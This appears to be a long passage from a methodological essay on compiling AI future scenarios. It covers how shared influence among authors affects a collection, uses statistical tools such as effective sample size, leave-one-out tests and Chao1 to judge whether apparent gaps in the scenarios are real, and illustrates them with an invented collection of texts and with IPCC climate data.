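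Averaging many estimates tends to cancel out independent mistakes, but not shared ones. If 100 people independently estimate the height of a tower, some guess too high and others too low, and the average is often close. If they all hear one confident guess first, most will stay near it, and their average may be little better than that guess. Similarly, 100 scenarios by people who read, fund and advise one another may contain only a few separate ideas about the future, and all 100 may omit a future that the group's leading members find boring.

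### Six traces to record

Compilers can't observe influence directly, but acknowledgements, references and funding statements contain evidence of it. The table lists six kinds of evidence to record for every text. The last column gives the entries for Sarma and colleagues' RAND report on forecasting AGI.

| Trace | Why it matters | Entry for the RAND report |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | The same people may write several texts | Sarma, Bhatt, Jacob and Steratore |
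| Funder | Funders choose whose work to support | RAND's operating income, philanthropic gifts and grants |
| Reviewers thanked | Reviewers can change the content | 20 people, including Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan |
| Scenarios cited | Writers borrow events and assumptions | AI 2027, among others |
| Place of publication | Readers of one forum see the same posts | RAND's website |
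| Language models used in drafting | A model may repeat the same ideas for different users | GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 |

The last trace, drafting by language models, is new, and few authors are as open about it as Sarma and colleagues, whose report is mostly machine-written. They saw no sign that the models' errors pushed the analysis in one direction, but they watched for blind spots that several models might share. Two think tanks that draft their scenarios with the same model may produce similar ones even if their staff have never met.

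A trace shows that people were in contact, not that they agree. Sarma and colleagues thank both Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, and Narayanan, whose work they cite for the view that AI will spread slowly through the economy. They observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI. The compiler should therefore treat a trace as a reason to check whether two texts are alike.

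The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) documents its contacts unusually well. While writing its scenarios, it exchanged ideas with the AI 2027 team and with Convergence Analysis, which runs a research programme on AI scenarios. It also joined the AI Scenarios Network, an informal study group that Convergence Analysis founded, and its members regularly criticised one another's drafts. Of the 18 reviewers CFG names, seven work or have worked for Convergence Analysis, AI 2027's publisher or CIGI, a Canadian think tank with its own set of AI scenarios.

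CFG also generally took the upper limit for its estimate of each year's largest training run from AI 2027's projection of the computing power available to the leading American company. Similar figures for computing power in the two works would therefore not be independent confirmation of either.

CFG did look for outside views. It excluded experts with direct ties to industry, recruited specialists in subjects such as Chinese AI governance, and studied scenarios by Shell and by climate researchers. Its record of the experts it consulted is careful but incomplete. CFG says it consulted 20 experts but names only 18, and it thanks Concordia AI for contributing several but lists nobody from that organisation.

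Influence can also enter through the coding scheme. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) sorts expert views by which of three outcomes they predict: the first actor to build very advanced AI dominates everyone else, humanity loses control and dies out or is permanently disempowered, or AI takes over many jobs without fundamentally changing civilisation. All four authors work for ControlAI or Conjecture, two organisations in London. A compiler who used these groups as codes would have no category for a scenario in which superintelligence transforms the world while power stays with many people.

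Scenarios written by people with different employers, or published in different types of source, aren't necessarily independent. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) examines how ideas develop and spread among people who work on AI safety through four channels, which are online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. A single community could supply a collection's forum posts, reports and contest entries. Members of the AI safety community also work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations, according to Princeton CITP, a policy research centre that hosted a talk on the study. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises the study as pointing to close-knit networks, heavy reliance on reputation and a possible "epistemic monoculture".

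### How separate AI safety and AI ethics research are

Researchers have measured how far this community is from AI ethics, the field closest to it. Roughly, safety researchers study how to keep capable AI systems under control, while ethics researchers study harms such as discrimination by systems already in use.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. With keywords and a language model, they picked out 6,442 on safety or ethics, then looked at who had written papers together. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. For safety researchers alone the figure was 73.5%, and for ethics researchers 68.2%. (The total can be higher than both because a collaboration across fields counts once in the total but lowers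 both of the separate figures.)

These three percentages are consistent if the calculation excludes the 51% of the network's 4,564 authors whose papers contain keywords from both fields. The 83.1% would then describe only specialists. That is still high, since pairing specialists at random would keep only about half of collaborations within a field, but it would not show that the whole research community is split in two.

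Roytburg and Miller's other results are weaker. They found that 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were connected by at most five co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the field labels at random. They also found that 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields, and they conclude that the connection depends on a few people. But the figure was 52.9% with random labels, so most of this concentration probably has little to do with the divide between safety and ethics.

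In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) found that, among 3,555 papers, 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never refer to the other field. They also had a language model rate how far each paper engages with the other field and combines the two fields' concerns, and classified 95.4% as disengaged. Some disengagement is to be expected, because a paper on a narrow technical problem has little reason to discuss the other field. The ratings are also uncertain. When the two researchers rated a subset themselves, their agreement with the model (Cohen's kappa) was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own ratings.

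Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report that only the safety papers imagine the world after AGI arrives. Ethics researchers do write scenarios, such as the newsroom stories by Barnett and colleagues, but these concern less advanced AI. A compiler who searches both fields for futures with AGI may therefore collect only safety researchers' ideas. The collection may then lack topics found almost exclusively in the ethics papers, such as racial disparity and environmental inequality.

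Neither study covers think tanks' scenarios or forum posts, so a compiler can't apply the percentages to a collection of scenarios. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia. If so, conference papers may be a poor guide to how isolated the scenario writers are.

### When writers agree because they share evidence

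Members of a community can reply that they agree because they have seen the same evidence, not because they copy one another. Astronomers, for example, all predict the same date for the next eclipse for this reason.

Sarma and colleagues make a similar argument about AGI. Expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and they think this agreement between independent methods strengthens the evidence. But they also say a few influential models shape expectations in research, industry and government. People who answer surveys or bet on prediction markets may have read about those models, which would make the methods less independent than they look. Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, "which can lead to correlated errors".

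Four checks can help to tell shared evidence from mutual influence:

- **Outsiders.** If economists or engineers with no ties to the community look at the same data and expect the same future, the data probably explain the agreement.
- **Arbitrary details.** Evidence about computing power may lead two writers to the same date for AGI, but not to the same sequence of a stolen model, a leak to the press and an emergency committee. Teachers detect copying in a similar way, by looking for identical wrong answers.
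- **Timing.** According to Sarma and colleagues, Kokotajlo moved his own forecast for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025. If other writers made the same change soon afterwards and cited only him, they probably followed him. If they cited new test results, they may have followed the evidence.
- **An experiment.** Researchers could give the same briefing to writers from several communities and compare their scenarios. Any systematic differences would come from the writers, because the briefing was the same.

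Climate researchers have an advantage here because they know which computer model produced each scenario and which climate target it was meant to meet. *Spread in climate policy scenarios unravelled* (Dekker et al., 2023) names both among the main reasons climate scenarios differ. An AI scenario rarely comes with such a clear record of its author's assumptions.

Even if the scenarios agree because they rely on the same evidence, they still count as only one line of evidence, and a mistake in it would affect them all. This explanation matters even less to someone looking for gaps in what the scenarios cover. Forum members may be right to expect fast progress, but their posts can't help a government that also wants to prepare for slow progress.

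### The IPCC scenario database

The best measurements of how one group's scenarios can dominate a collection come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. For its Sixth Assessment Report, modelling teams voluntarily submitted 2,304 global scenarios of future emissions. The report drew its statistics from the 1,202 that passed the IPCC's vetting and received an estimate of the warming they would cause.

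Sognnaes and Peters (2025), in *Influence of individual models and studies on quantitative mitigation findings*, counted how many of the 1,202 scenarios came from each model and study. Four models produced two thirds of them, and a single study contributed almost half. More than 50 models had submitted scenarios, but only 13 had any among the 1,202, so most of the variety in models was lost before anyone calculated statistics.

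Sognnaes and Peters then examined the 97 scenarios that limit warming to 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot. The REMIND model produced 41 of these, or 42%. The largest study, ENGAGE, contributed 25, or 26%, well below the half of the whole set that came from one study. They took 27 figures from the IPCC's summary for policymakers and recalculated the medians after removing each model and each study in turn. The table shows some of the results, with cuts measured from 2019.

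| Median for 1.5 °C scenarios | All 97 | Without REMIND | Without ENGAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in greenhouse gases by 2030 | 43% | 50% | 43% |
| Cut in CO₂ by 2030 | 48% | 56% | 46% |
| Cut in coal use by 2050 | 95% | 83% | 96% |
| Cut in gas use by 2050 | 43% | 29% | 42% |
| Net-zero greenhouse gases | 2098 | After 2100 | 2084 |
| Net-zero CO₂ | 2052 | 2052 | 2051 |

The 43% cut matters most in politics because governments wrote it into the agreement they reached at Sharm el-Sheikh in 2022. Without one model, it would have been 50%. For coal, removing REMIND changes the 1.5 °C median to 83%, the same as the median for scenarios that limit warming to 2 °C, so the choice of models affected this figure as much as the choice between the two climate targets.

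One cause is that REMIND cuts emissions more slowly than most models at first, and uses less coal but more oil. Another is that many ENGAGE scenarios, by design, don't reach net-zero greenhouse gases before 2100. Few scenarios reach net zero around 2098, so removing a handful also moves the median net-zero date by years.

The date for net-zero CO₂ hardly changed, because the two models with the most scenarios both give dates close to the median. A dominant source distorts a result only if its scenarios also differ from the rest, which they often did. For 16 of the 27 figures, the published median was closer to REMIND's own median than to the median of all the other models combined.

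Comparisons between groups of scenarios can go wrong in the same way. REMIND is most often the dominant model among scenarios with little or no overshoot, while MESSAGE is most often dominant among those with high overshoot. Comparing the two groups to learn the effects of overshoot may therefore partly measure differences between the models. Someone compiling AI scenarios would have the same problem if forum members wrote most of the fast scenarios and civil servants wrote most of the slow ones.

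Even the 13 models are not fully independent of one another. CICERO, the institute where Sognnaes and Peters work, notes in its article *Uneven representation of scenarios in IPCC report can lead to biased recommendations* that most of the models come from European institutions. Gusheva, Pfenninger and Lilliestam (2024), in *Past peak prominence*, found that a small number of men in Western Europe and the US dominate this kind of modelling.

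The parallel with AI scenarios is imperfect. A model uses much the same equations each time, so its scenarios probably resemble one another more reliably than posts by people who share a forum do.

### Why equal weights did not solve the problem

An obvious remedy is to give every model the same total weight, however many scenarios it produced. Sognnaes and Peters tried this, and the median cut in coal use fell from 95% to 83%, just as it did without REMIND. They also tried giving every study the same weight. For net-zero greenhouse gases, the two methods moved the date in opposite directions:

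| What gets equal weight | Median year of net-zero greenhouse gases |
|---|---|
| Each scenario | 2098 |
| Each study | 2085 |
| Each model | After 2100 |

Nobody knows which of these is right, because a scenario's outcome can depend on the model, the study or both. A compiler of AI scenarios would likewise have to choose whether to give equal weight to each author, each organisation or each forum.

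Weights also can't make up for missing scenarios, so weighting 13 models equally doesn't represent the dozens whose scenarios were never submitted or didn't pass. Pollsters can correct an unbalanced sample because they know, for example, how many young people live in the country, but Sognnaes and Peters point out that the population of climate scenarios is undefined. It could be all published scenarios, or all plausible ones, including those that nobody has modelled.

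Climate scientists sometimes give more weight to physical climate models that reproduce past observations well and that don't share code or ideas with others. For the models behind emissions scenarios, researchers have no agreed test of performance and have done little work on how the models depend on one another. Equal weights per model may also hide useful variety, since different studies use the same model to answer different questions. (Beath and colleagues have proposed more elaborate weights for climate scenarios.)

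Sognnaes and Peters recommend that the IPCC rely less on medians, report the full range of outcomes and explain which assumptions lead to which results. They also suggest testing each finding by removing one model or study at a time. Compilers of AI scenarios can use the same test without deciding how much weight each text deserves.

### Effective sample size

Another measure, the *effective sample size*, estimates how many independent texts a group of related texts is worth. Survey statisticians use it when they interview several people from the same village. If the texts fall into clusters of equal size, the formula is:

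effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here *n* is the number of texts, *m* is the number in each cluster, and *r* measures how similar texts in the same cluster are to each other. If *r* is 0, texts in the same cluster are no more alike than texts from different clusters, and the result is *n*. If *r* is 1, texts in the same cluster are identical on the variable being measured, and the result is the number of clusters.

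The formula comes from the variance of an average. For *n* independent values, this is σ²/*n*, where σ² is the variance of a single value. In a cluster of *m* texts, each value is also correlated with *m* − 1 others, which multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. Dividing *n* by this factor gives the number of independent texts whose average would be equally uncertain.

Suppose the 40 invented forum posts come from four circles of ten people who cite and advise one another, and *r* is 0.3. Then the posts count as about 11:

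40 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 40 / 3.7 ≈ 11

The compiler can estimate *r* from the coded texts. Say that the 20 posts with fast progress and rule by AI systems are spread over the four circles as nine, six, three and two. Two posts agree if both describe this future or neither does. Within circles, 110 of the 180 possible pairs agree, or 61%. Between circles, 270 of 600 do, or 45%. As with Cohen's kappa, *r* is the extra agreement divided by the most there could have been:

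r = (0.61 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45) ≈ 0.29

With only four circles, this estimate is rough. The posts would count as 21 if *r* were really 0.1, and as 6 if it were 0.6. The compiler also needs a separate estimate for each variable, because members of a circle may agree about the speed of AI progress but disagree about who ends up in power.

The lower number makes any percentage much less certain. Half of the posts describe fast progress and rule by AI systems. If the 40 posts were independent random draws, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 65%. With 11 independent draws, the range is about 20% to 80%.

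Reading more posts from the same four circles adds little. Four hundred posts, 100 from each circle, would count as 13, and the total could never exceed 4 / 0.3, or 13.3, however many posts were read. Adding ten texts by unconnected writers would raise the total more than going from 40 posts to 400 within these circles.

Adding related texts can even make a collection less informative. Suppose that the other 80 invented texts are independent and that a given future is equally common inside and outside the forum. Counted equally, all 120 texts would then be worth only about 63 independent ones, fewer than the 80 alone, because the forum's shared leanings would add more error to the average than its 40 posts would remove.

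The formula assumes that the circles don't influence one another, which is doubtful if people in all four have read AI 2027. It also applies only to percentages, not to whether a cell is filled, because a single post is enough to fill one.

### Leaving out the forum posts

The compiler can repeat Sognnaes and Peters's test on the invented collection, removing one source type at a time. The table gives the share of scenarios in each cell.

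| Collection | Texts | Fast, one actor | Fast, many actors | Fast, AI systems | Slow, one actor | Slow, many actors | Slow, AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sources | 120 | 18.3% | 23.3% | 32.5% | 7.5% | 15.0% | 3.3% |
| Without reports | 90 | 15.6% | 24.4% | 34.4% | 7.8% | 13.3% | 4.4% |
| Without forum posts | 80 | 15.0% | 30.0% | 23.8% | 10.0% | 20.0% | 1.3% |
| Without contest entries | 100 | 22.0% | 14.0% | 39.0% | 9.0% | 12.0% | 4.0% |
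| Without science fiction | 100 | 19.0% | 26.0% | 29.0% | 6.0% | 17.0% | 3.0% |
| Without non-English sources | 110 | 19.1% | 23.6% | 34.5% | 5.5% | 13.6% | 3.6% |

Without the forum posts, the share of scenarios with fast progress and rule by AI systems falls from 32.5% to 23.8%, and the share with slow progress and one actor in power rises from 7.5% to 10%. Fast progress with many actors in power becomes the most common future, which happens in no other row. Because the original ranking depends on one forum, the compiler shouldn't report that writers in general most often imagine fast progress and rule by AI systems. The new ranking is no more reliable, since 14 of the 24 scenarios in its top category are contest entries, and the contest's rules required power to be shared.

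The link between a scenario's speed and AI systems ending up in power depends less on the forum posts. In the full collection, AI systems end up in power in 44% of the fast scenarios and 13% of the slow ones. Without the forum posts, the figures are 35% and 4%, so the difference is still about 31 percentage points.

Removing a source type is only a rough way to remove a community, because the community's members may also have written some of the reports. Suppose the traces show that forum members wrote ten of the 30 reports, and that six of those ten describe fast progress and rule by AI systems. If the compiler also removes those ten, the share of scenarios describing that future falls to 13 of the remaining 70, or 19%.

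The test can also show which cells depend on one community. Four scenarios combine slow progress with rule by AI systems, and three of them are forum posts by different members. The fourth is a science fiction story, so a compiler who had never searched the forum might have reported a gap.

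## Testing whether a gap is real

None of the 30 reports in the invented collection combines slow progress with rule by AI systems, and only four of all 120 scenarios do. A compiler might conclude that people who write reports neglect this future. Before saying so in print, they should answer five questions about the empty cell. The early ones take minutes and the last may take weeks:

1. Is the combination logically possible?
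2. Did the rules of a source forbid it?
3. Could the cell be empty by chance?
4. Does the gap remain under other inclusion rules?
5. Does a search for this particular future find anything?

### Impossible and forbidden combinations

A cell is impossible only if the definitions of its values contradict each other. Suppose one variable records whether AGI ever arrives and another records the year it arrives. No scenario can have "never" for the first and "2035" for the second, so the compiler can delete that cell.

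If a cell can be ruled out only by a claim about the world, such as that people would notice AI systems taking over and stop them, then it is merely implausible and should stay in the table. Writers may have neglected it because they made the same assumption. A cell can be checked quickly by trying to write its scenario in two sentences. For slow progress with rule by AI systems, they could be: "Over sixty years, companies and ministries let AI systems make one kind of decision after another. By the time anyone wants to overrule the systems, nobody knows how to run the economy without them." This scenario may be unlikely, but it is coherent, so the cell passes the test.

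The compiler then checks whether each source's rules explain its zeros. The invented table has 30 entries, one for each combination of five source types and six futures, and six are zero. The contest's rules account for four. The other two are in the reports and the non-English sources, both for the future that combines slow progress with rule by AI systems.

Forbidden cells also distort the shares of cells that aren't empty. Removing the contest entries raises the share of scenarios with slow progress and one actor in power from 7.5% to 9%.

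### Could the cell be empty by chance?

A small sample often misses something fairly common. To see how common a future could be and still be absent from 30 reports, let *p* be its true share among all reports. If someone drew the 30 at random, the chance that none of them describes it is (1 − p)³⁰. Setting this chance at 5% gives the largest share that remains reasonably compatible with finding none:

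(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

If a compiler samples 30 reports and finds none that describe slow progress with rule by AI systems, nearly one report in ten could still describe it. This is the 95% upper bound, which statisticians often approximate with the rule of three by dividing 3 by the sample size, giving 10% here.

The calculation treats the reports as independent. If they came from five groups of six related reports, with a similarity of 0.3 within each group, the clustering formula would count them as only 12 independent reports. The upper bound would then rise to 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or about 22%. Even this figure is rough, because the compiler can't estimate similarity from a cell in which every report has the same value and has to take the 0.3 from another variable.

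Comparing the reports with another source also helps. Three of the 40 forum posts, or 7.5%, describe this future. If it were equally common in reports, a random sample of 30 would contain none about 10% of the time, and a sample of 12 about 39% of the time. Finding none in the reports is therefore weak evidence that report writers neglect a future that forum members describe. To lower the upper bound to 1%, the compiler would need about 300 independent reports.

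Finer coding makes empty cells much more common. If the compiler adds four yes-or-no variables to speed and power, the table grows to 96 cells. These variables could be whether governments sign an agreement on AI, whether anyone can download the strongest models, whether most people lose their jobs, and whether there is a war. Even if all 96 combinations were equally common, 120 random scenarios would leave about 27 cells empty by chance, so a list of empty cells would include many that don't reflect a real gap.

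### Estimating how many combinations are missing

Ecologists have a similar problem when they count the species in a forest. They never see them all, but they can estimate roughly how many they missed from the rare species they did see. If they saw many species only once, they probably missed many others, but if they saw every species at least five times, they probably found nearly all of them.

Anne Chao turned this into a formula in 1984, now known as *Chao1*. It uses the number of species seen exactly once, f₁, and exactly twice, f₂:

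estimated total ≥ species seen + f₁² / (2f₂)

To see why, suppose there are S species, all equally easy to spot, and each turns up λ times on average. Under the Poisson distribution, the usual formula for random counts, the expected number of species seen zero times is Se^(−λ), once is Sλe^(−λ), and twice is Sλ²e^(−λ)/2. Squaring the second number and dividing by twice the third gives exactly the first. If some species are harder to spot than others, this calculation gives too low a number on average, so the result is a lower bound. *Getting It All from the Crowd* (2012) reports that Chao found it still did well on her test data.

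For AI scenarios, each combination of values can play the part of a species. Suppose the 120 invented scenarios fill 45 of the 96 cells. Eighteen combinations occur once and nine occur twice:

45 + 18² / (2 × 9) = 45 + 18 = 63

So at least 18 more combinations probably exist in the texts the compiler drew on. The formula doesn't show which of the 51 empty cells they belong in.

A related estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, concerns texts rather than combinations. As *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice* (2013) explains, the share of a community that belongs to unseen species is roughly the share of the sample that belongs to species seen once. Here that is 18 of 120, or 15%. The rest is the *coverage*:

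1 − 18/120 = 85%

The next scenario the compiler codes, if found in the same way, has about a 15% chance of showing a combination new to the collection. The next 20 scenarios should add about three new combinations.

Coverage of 85% sounds reassuring, but the missing combinations are rare ones and would take a long time to find. A later extension of Chao1 estimates how many more observations it would take to see them all. If *x* is that number divided by the present sample size, then:

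2f₁(1 + x) = e^(2f₂x/f₁)

With 18 and 9, x is about 5.4, so the compiler would need roughly 650 more scenarios. Someone looking for neglected futures would probably do better to search for particular ones than to code that many more texts.

### Lost stories about King Arthur

The best-known use of these formulas on literature is *Forgotten Books* (Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues, 2022), which estimates how many medieval stories of knights and heroes have disappeared. It treats each story as a species and each surviving manuscript of it as a sighting. A story with no surviving manuscript is lost, just as a species that nobody sees is missing from an ecologist's list.

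They counted 799 stories in 3,648 manuscripts, in Dutch, English, French, German, Icelandic and Irish. Of these stories, 326 survive in a single manuscript and 143 in two. Chao1 gives:

799 + 326² / (2 × 143) ≈ 1,170

About 68% of the stories have therefore survived, with a 95% range of 63% to 74%. Since 1,170 is a lower bound on the total number of stories, the true survival rate could be lower. The rate varies considerably by language, with an estimated 81% of the Irish stories surviving but only 39% of the English ones. Of the 69 surviving English stories, 42 exist in a single copy.

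The extension of Chao1 suggests that about 40,600 manuscripts once existed, of which 9% survive. Historians had already estimated survival at about 7% by checking which books in medieval library catalogues still exist. The two methods use different evidence, so their rough agreement is some reason to trust the formula. Compilers of AI scenarios have no such catalogue to check their estimate against.

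In *On the Transmission of Texts*, Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau (2025) object that the method ignores how manuscripts came to exist. Scribes copied manuscripts from one another over centuries while others were being destroyed, so manuscripts of different dates are not equivalent sightings. The paper simulates this process by giving every manuscript a chance of being copied and a chance of being lost at each step. For French stories, it estimates that up to 60% of the texts and 99% of the manuscripts disappeared, compared with Kestemont and colleagues' estimates of about 47% and 95%. The paper calls its results consistent with the earlier ones, but it estimates that one manuscript in a hundred survives rather than one in twenty.

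### Why the formulas fit AI scenarios less well

Chao1 needs few assumptions. It allows some species to be far more common or easier to spot than others. But according to Kestemont and colleagues, observers must detect each item independently and classify it correctly.

AI scenarios are often not independent, because their authors read one another. Suppose six of the 18 combinations that occur once gain a second text because another author rewrites the story with new names. The collection grows to 126 texts, with 12 combinations seen once and 15 seen twice. The estimated number of missing combinations falls from 18 to about 5, and coverage rises from 85% to 90%, even though the compiler has only added six copies. *Estimating the Impact of Unknown Unknowns on Aggregate Query Results* (2015) notes that a sample looks more complete when it has more duplicates relative to single sightings.

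Particular AI futures seem to cluster in particular communities, so a compiler should at least repeat the calculation counting only one text per community for each combination. Kestemont and colleagues could largely ignore this kind of dependence, because particular stories rarely cluster in particular libraries.

Coding errors have the opposite effect and inflate the estimated total. Coding a scenario takes more judgment than identifying the story in a medieval manuscript, because a coder has to decide, for example, whether a novel's vaguely described government counts as "one actor". If coders are right 95% of the time on each of six variables, and their errors are independent, they get the whole combination right only 74% of the time. Many of the mistakes will produce odd combinations that occur only once. If six of the 18 combinations seen once were errors and really belonged with common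 combinations, the estimated total would fall from 63 to 47.

Choosing stories for variety has a similar effect. If critics pick one story of each kind, every combination occurs only once, so the estimated coverage is zero even if they know the literature well.

The formula doesn't account for some differences between medieval stories and AI scenarios. People publish new AI scenarios every month, unlike medieval romances, so any estimate needs a date. Scholars had also already agreed on most of the list of medieval stories, whereas a compiler creates the combinations by choosing variables. Adding a seventh variable would change both figures, 45 and 63. Like the mark-and-recapture estimate, this one covers only texts that the search could have found.

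Given these problems, I would treat 63 as a sign that the list of 45 is incomplete, but I wouldn't quote it as the number of AI futures people have imagined.

### Recounting under other rules

Whether a cell is empty or thin may depend on which texts the compiler admitted. The table shows the two thinnest cells of the invented collection, recalculated under narrower rules.

| Texts admitted | Number | Slow, one actor | Slow, AI systems |
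|---|---|---|---|
| All sources | 120 | 9 (7.5%) | 4 (3.3%) |
| English only | 110 | 6 (5.5%) | 4 (3.6%) |
| Reports and forum posts only | 70 | 3 (4.3%) | 3 (4.3%) |
| Reports only | 30 | 2 (6.7%) | 0 |

Scenarios in which progress is slow and one actor holds power become rarer as the compiler drops non-English texts and then fiction and contest entries. Six of the nine such scenarios come from science fiction and non-English sources. A compiler who read only English reports and forum posts might notice that those sources neglect this future and wrongly conclude that writers in general do too.

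The ranking also changes. In the full collection, slow progress with rule by AI systems is the rarest future by a clear margin. Among reports and forum posts, another future is equally rare.

These numbers are small, though, and three out of 70 is compatible with a true share of about 1% to 12%, so the fall from 7.5% to 4.3% could be chance. A gap is more credible if it appears under every reasonable rule, and a compiler who finds it under only one should name that rule in the same sentence as the gap.

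### Searching for the missing scenario

The last test is to search for new texts that describe the missing future, since the earlier tests only recheck how the compiler counted texts they already had. If that future combines slow progress with rule by AI systems, the compiler might search for phrases such as "gradual handover" and "loss of human control over decades", and consult political scientists who study how officials come to depend on machines. They should also search the sources that the first search covered worst, and post a public request for examples.

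A text found this way fills the cell but should not count toward the percentages, because the compiler picked it for its content. If such texts counted, a compiler could make any future look common by searching for it hard enough.

If the search finds nothing, the strength of the evidence for a gap depends on how good the search was. The compiler can test it, as with the original search, by checking whether it finds known texts about as obscure as the missing one would be. Suppose the compiler initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a suitable report exists. If the search finds texts this obscure 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers that probability to 17%. If it finds them 30% of the time, the probability falls only to 41%.

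### Do positive visions leave out the transition?

One example of a claimed gap comes from a survey of positive visions of life after AGI, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026. The survey finds that these visions tend to describe a good world without explaining the transition to it. They include little about the period in which AI is advancing quickly, institutions for cooperation are unfinished, and someone might seize power. If the claim is true, people who want a good future can choose among several visions of one but have few accounts of how to reach it.

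The survey groups writings into five overlapping clusters. In the first, AI makes everyone so rich that cooperation benefits them more than conflict. In the second, each person has a protected right to leave any community. In the third, humanity keeps its options open until it understands its values better. In the fourth, humans negotiate a share of the universe with more powerful AI systems. In the fifth, AI works out what people would want on reflection. Five shorter entries cover ideas such as ending suffering through biotechnology and merging humans with AI.

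The author acknowledges that the list is incomplete and draws almost entirely on writing about AI safety, effective altruism, rationalism and analytic philosophy. It leaves out visions in which humanity willingly cedes the future to AI, because people disagree about whether these are positive. The survey covers broad structures, such as incentives and rights, and mostly excludes detailed worldbuilding.

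The decision to mostly set worldbuilding aside matters most here, because someone who builds a detailed world is more likely to explain how it came about than someone who argues for a principle. The survey therefore probably left out many of the texts that could have filled the gap. A writer on incentives can still discuss the transition, so the cell is not a structural zero, but the inclusion rule leaves fewer texts in it.

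Chance is hard to rule out with so few visions. If the five clusters and five shorter entries were ten visions drawn at random, and none explained the transition, the upper bound on the true share that do would still be 26%. In fact, they are not a random sample, and according to the survey, visions only "tend to" lack such an account.

The entries in the Future of Life Institute's 2022 contest are an obvious place to search, because every team had to submit a timeline. *A year-by-year timeline to 2045* (dw2, 2022) presents one entrant's response to this requirement. However, a team could fill all 24 years with inventions and treaties without explaining why any of them happened, and the institute's example of an event was "X invented". The institute did ask how each world had kept AGI safe, but limited the answer to 250 words.

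A coder can separate the two with a four-point scale:

| Code | What the text provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | Only the end state |
| 1 | Dated events, with little about what caused them |
| 2 | Causes that connect the present to the end state |
| 3 | Causes, and a reason why nobody seizes power or loses control of AI on the way |

At least one finalist, World-88, reaches the top of this scale. Wagner (2022), in *[Fiction] Improved Governance on the Critical Path to AI Alignment by 2045*, describes a world in which China encourages local governments to automate their administration in 2024. Some go further and use AI to set taxes or evaluate policies. The reforms work well, so rival regions and countries copy them to keep up economically, and each reform makes the next easier.

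Military AI spreads at the same time. In 2038, AI systems on both sides of the South China Sea respond to each other's movements by recommending ever more aggressive deployments. For about a day, the US and China each believe that the other is invading. Talks end the crisis, and the scare leads to an agreement in 2040 that merges the top AI projects and controls chip factories and supercomputers. Researchers discover designs for truly superhuman AI only a few years later, after the controls are in place.

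This is an account of the transition, with causes and a reason why no single country wins the race. The account may not be convincing. Wagner himself writes that humanity "lucks out" in his story, and warns readers not to take any contest entry as evidence that things will be fine.

Other finalists are harder to classify from their descriptions. The Future of Life Institute's podcast page for the first-place winner, "To Light", mostly describes the world of 2045, in which a pill designed by AI prevents most diseases. The page for "Core Central", by seven academics, mentions a central AGI system and praises the entry's realistic messiness. World-313 is also by a team of seven and may be the same entry. Wagner compares it to a future history in a UN report, which suggests that the entry explains more of how its world came about. His summary of World-262 mentions a government chosen by lot and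 AI that lets people talk to animals, but not how either came about. Coders who worked from these descriptions would give several entries a 0, even though the full timelines might justify a higher score.

A wider search finds more candidates. *Two new AI futures mapped out* announces two scenarios for 2035 from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit, with timelines, tensions and the conditions that would make each possible. AI 2040, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is mostly about the transition. It came out after the survey, so the survey could not have included it.

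So it would be wrong to report that nobody has written a positive vision with an account of the transition. These counterexamples are consistent with the survey's weaker claim that most lack one. The contest entries can't refute that claim either, because the contest required timelines, so its entries aren't typical. Measuring how common such accounts are would require drawing positive visions at random from several kinds of source and coding them on a scale like the one above.

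*Summary of our workshop on post-AGI outcomes* makes a stronger complaint, that nobody has proposed "any especially plausible trajectory in which human interests are respected post-AGI". This isn't independent confirmation of the survey, because both come from closely connected forums, and it is a different kind of claim because it depends on a judgment of plausibility. World-88 doesn't refute it, because the writer could reply that a story in which humanity gets lucky isn't especially plausible. To test the claim, several people with different views would have to rate the plausibility of the existing accounts. If they all gave low ratings, the missing text would be a believable account of the transition, but a compiler who recorded only whether a text described the transition would count the cell as filled.

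## Weighting scenarios by influence, readership or quality

A single text can fill a cell even if hardly anyone has read it. But once compilers report how common a future is, they have to decide how much each text counts. They have five main options, which answer different questions:

| How the compiler counts | Question this answers |
|---|---|
| Each scenario once | Which futures have people written down, and how often? |
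| Equal weight for each source type or community | What would the picture be if no group counted more for writing more? |
| By readership | Which futures have people read about? |
| By influence on decisions | Which futures may have changed what governments or companies did? |
| By quality | What do the most careful texts describe? |

Counting each scenario once requires the fewest judgements, and anyone with the coded table can check the result. It also suits a search for futures missing from the collection, because an unread story counts as much as a bestseller. However, it gives the most weight to whoever writes the most scenarios.

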